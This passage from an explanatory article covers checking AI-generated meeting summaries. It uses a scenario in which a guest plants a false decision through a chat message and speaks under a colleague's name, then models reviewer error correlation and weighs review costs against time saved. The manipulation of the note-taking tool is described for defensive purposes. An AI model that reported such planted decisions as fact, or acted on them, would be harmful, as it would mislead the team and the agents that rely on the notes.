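| Ben's chat message has produced a false decision | The notes report a choice and give Dev a contract to send | The chat log shows Ben as the only source. Ana rejects the decision and Dev rejects the task |
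| The software has confused Chloe's voice with Dev's | The test has a different owner | The recording has Chloe's voice, and she accepts the task |
| Ben has spoken under Chloe's name | The test has moved to May | Chloe says that she never changed the date, and the recording has Ben's voice |

Chloe catches the effect of Ben's careful phrasing because the first line of her own note has no equivalent in the summary.

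Ella checks that someone has resolved each difference, puts the postponement at the top and sends the corrected notes to everyone who received the draft, including Ben. She doesn't have to decide whether he cheated. The team can investigate the chat message separately.

The procedure can still fail. Ana might forget to mention the postponement in her closing statement, or Chloe might leave early and copy her note from the generated summary. If Ben had used a convincing copy of Chloe's voice, the recording would support the wrong date, and Ella would have to weigh it against Chloe's note and Ana's memory. The procedure also depends on attendees wanting an honest record. If Ana and Dev had both decided to help Ben, Chloe's note would be the only sign of a problem.

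### Why a second reviewer may add little

A company might ask two people to review important notes. If each misses 30% of errors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

Independent here means that an error that fools one reviewer is no more likely than any other to fool the second. If *m* is the share of errors that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

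*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and 1 means the reviewers always miss the same errors. The table shows the formula's results for invented numbers.

| Reviewers | Each misses | Correlation | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a separate note | 30% | None | 30% |
| Two, each with a separate note | 30% | 0 | 9% |
| Two who read the same summary first | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
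| Two who read the same summary first and become less accurate | 50% | 0.5 | 37.5% |

If both reviewers read the same false summary first, their errors are no longer independent, because the summary pushes them towards the same mistake. Neither is reminded of the postponement if the summary omits it, and both may adopt a plausible false decision if it includes one. The summary may also make each reviewer less accurate, as in the last row, where two reviewers let through more errors than one person who wrote a note first.

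Separate notes don't guarantee independence either, because both reviewers might have misheard Ana or been distracted by the same slide. So 9% is close to the best a company can hope for with these numbers. It helps to choose reviewers who focused on different things, such as Chloe for the technical conditions and Dev for the money, and to keep them from discussing the notes until both have finished.

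To estimate how independent its reviewers are, a company could insert 20 known errors, including some omissions, into a copy of approved notes from an old meeting and ask two people who attended to check it separately. If each missed six errors, about two would be the same by chance. If five were the same, the second reviewer added little, catching only one error that the first had missed. The company would have to keep the test copy out of its real records and away from any assistant that searches them.

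### What official guidance asks for

Universities that offer Zoom's note-taker tell their staff to review its output. Boston University asks them to check a summary for accuracy and suitability before distributing it to other attendees. Northwestern University's *Zoom AI Companion for Meetings and Risks of Third-Party AI Bots* tells users to review summaries for accuracy and edit them where necessary before sharing. It also says that a summary doesn't fully replace note-taking.

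This is sensible advice, but neither university explains what a reviewer should compare the summary with. Someone could follow it by reading the summary once, finding nothing odd and sending it out with Ana's decision missing. Northwestern University also warns against using AI tools to quote or paraphrase a discussion, because they can get the tone wrong or lack context. Taken literally, this warning would rule out most uses of a meeting summary.

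The Australian and British guidance for boards is stricter, because it doesn't allow AI notes to replace formal minutes. But if the board approves those minutes only at its next meeting, as Clifford Chance recommends, directors may have read the draft and forgotten some of the discussion by then. The company secretary should therefore compare the AI draft with a separate note within a day, and leave only the formal approval for the next meeting.

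A company that may need its notes in court should also keep a record of the review. Saunders describes a Californian case from April 2026 in which one side filed an Otter transcript of a meeting between the lawyers. The judge refused to consider it because "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness". Chloe's note, the list of corrections and Ella's approval would show that someone had checked the team's notes, though a court might still not accept them.

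### Whether review cancels the time saved

This review gives no protection if people skip it, and they may do so if it takes longer than writing the minutes by hand. Axios notes that double-checking AI output can use up the hours that the tools save, and that workers with more to do are bound to cut corners.

The saving may also be small to begin with. In the Copilot trial, regular users spent about 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but the time people spent in meetings didn't change significantly. Saunders points out that participants in a British government trial believed Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day, while the randomised trial measured a saving of about 12 minutes a week. The 12-minute figure is an average over everyone offered the tool, including people who hardly used it.

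For Ana's meeting, the steps might take 14 minutes of staff time. Three employees each spend a minute on the closing statement, Chloe spends two minutes on her note and four on the comparison, she and Dev each take a minute to confirm their tasks, and Ella needs three minutes. If writing the minutes by hand takes half an hour, the team still saves 16 minutes. But if finding a disputed passage in the recording takes four minutes, four disputes would cancel the saving.

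A complete check takes far longer, because the reviewer has to listen to the whole meeting again. For an hour-long meeting, that takes twice as long as writing the minutes by hand. So the objection is right about complete checks, but it is much weaker against a short note and a search for disputed items.

Whether 14 minutes is worth spending depends on what an error could cost. Suppose that staff time costs $60 an hour, 1% of summaries contain a serious error, and the review catches 70% of those errors. The review then costs $14 and pays for itself if a serious error would cost more than:

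$14 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7) = $2,000

If the error could lead to a mistaken $50,000 purchase, the review would prevent an average loss of $350 per meeting. For a weekly catch-up where the worst result is a duplicated task, it would cost more than it saved. A company could therefore set different levels of review:

| Meeting | Review |
|---|---|
| Routine catch-up with easily reversible tasks | The chair states the decisions aloud, owners confirm their tasks and the notes stay marked as a draft |
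| Project meeting with deadlines or spending | All six steps, with one reviewer |
| Board meeting, contract, dismissal or safety decision | All six steps, with two separate notes, and the company keeps the recording until it has approved the minutes |

Whatever the topic, the level of review should be higher when a guest stands to gain from the decision, when some readers missed the meeting, or when an agent can act on the notes without asking anyone. At least the first two apply to Ana's meeting.

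The calculation treats errors as accidents, but an attacker can choose where to plant one. If Ben learns that the company checks only contract meetings, he might try to get his false decision into the notes of an ordinary progress call. Reviewing a random tenth of routine meetings would make that riskier for him and show whether the assumed 1% is realistic.

For the most important meetings, it may be better to give up the time saving and have a person write the minutes. The minute-taker can then check the AI-generated summary for anything they forgot, but only after finishing their draft, so that the summary doesn't influence what they write first.
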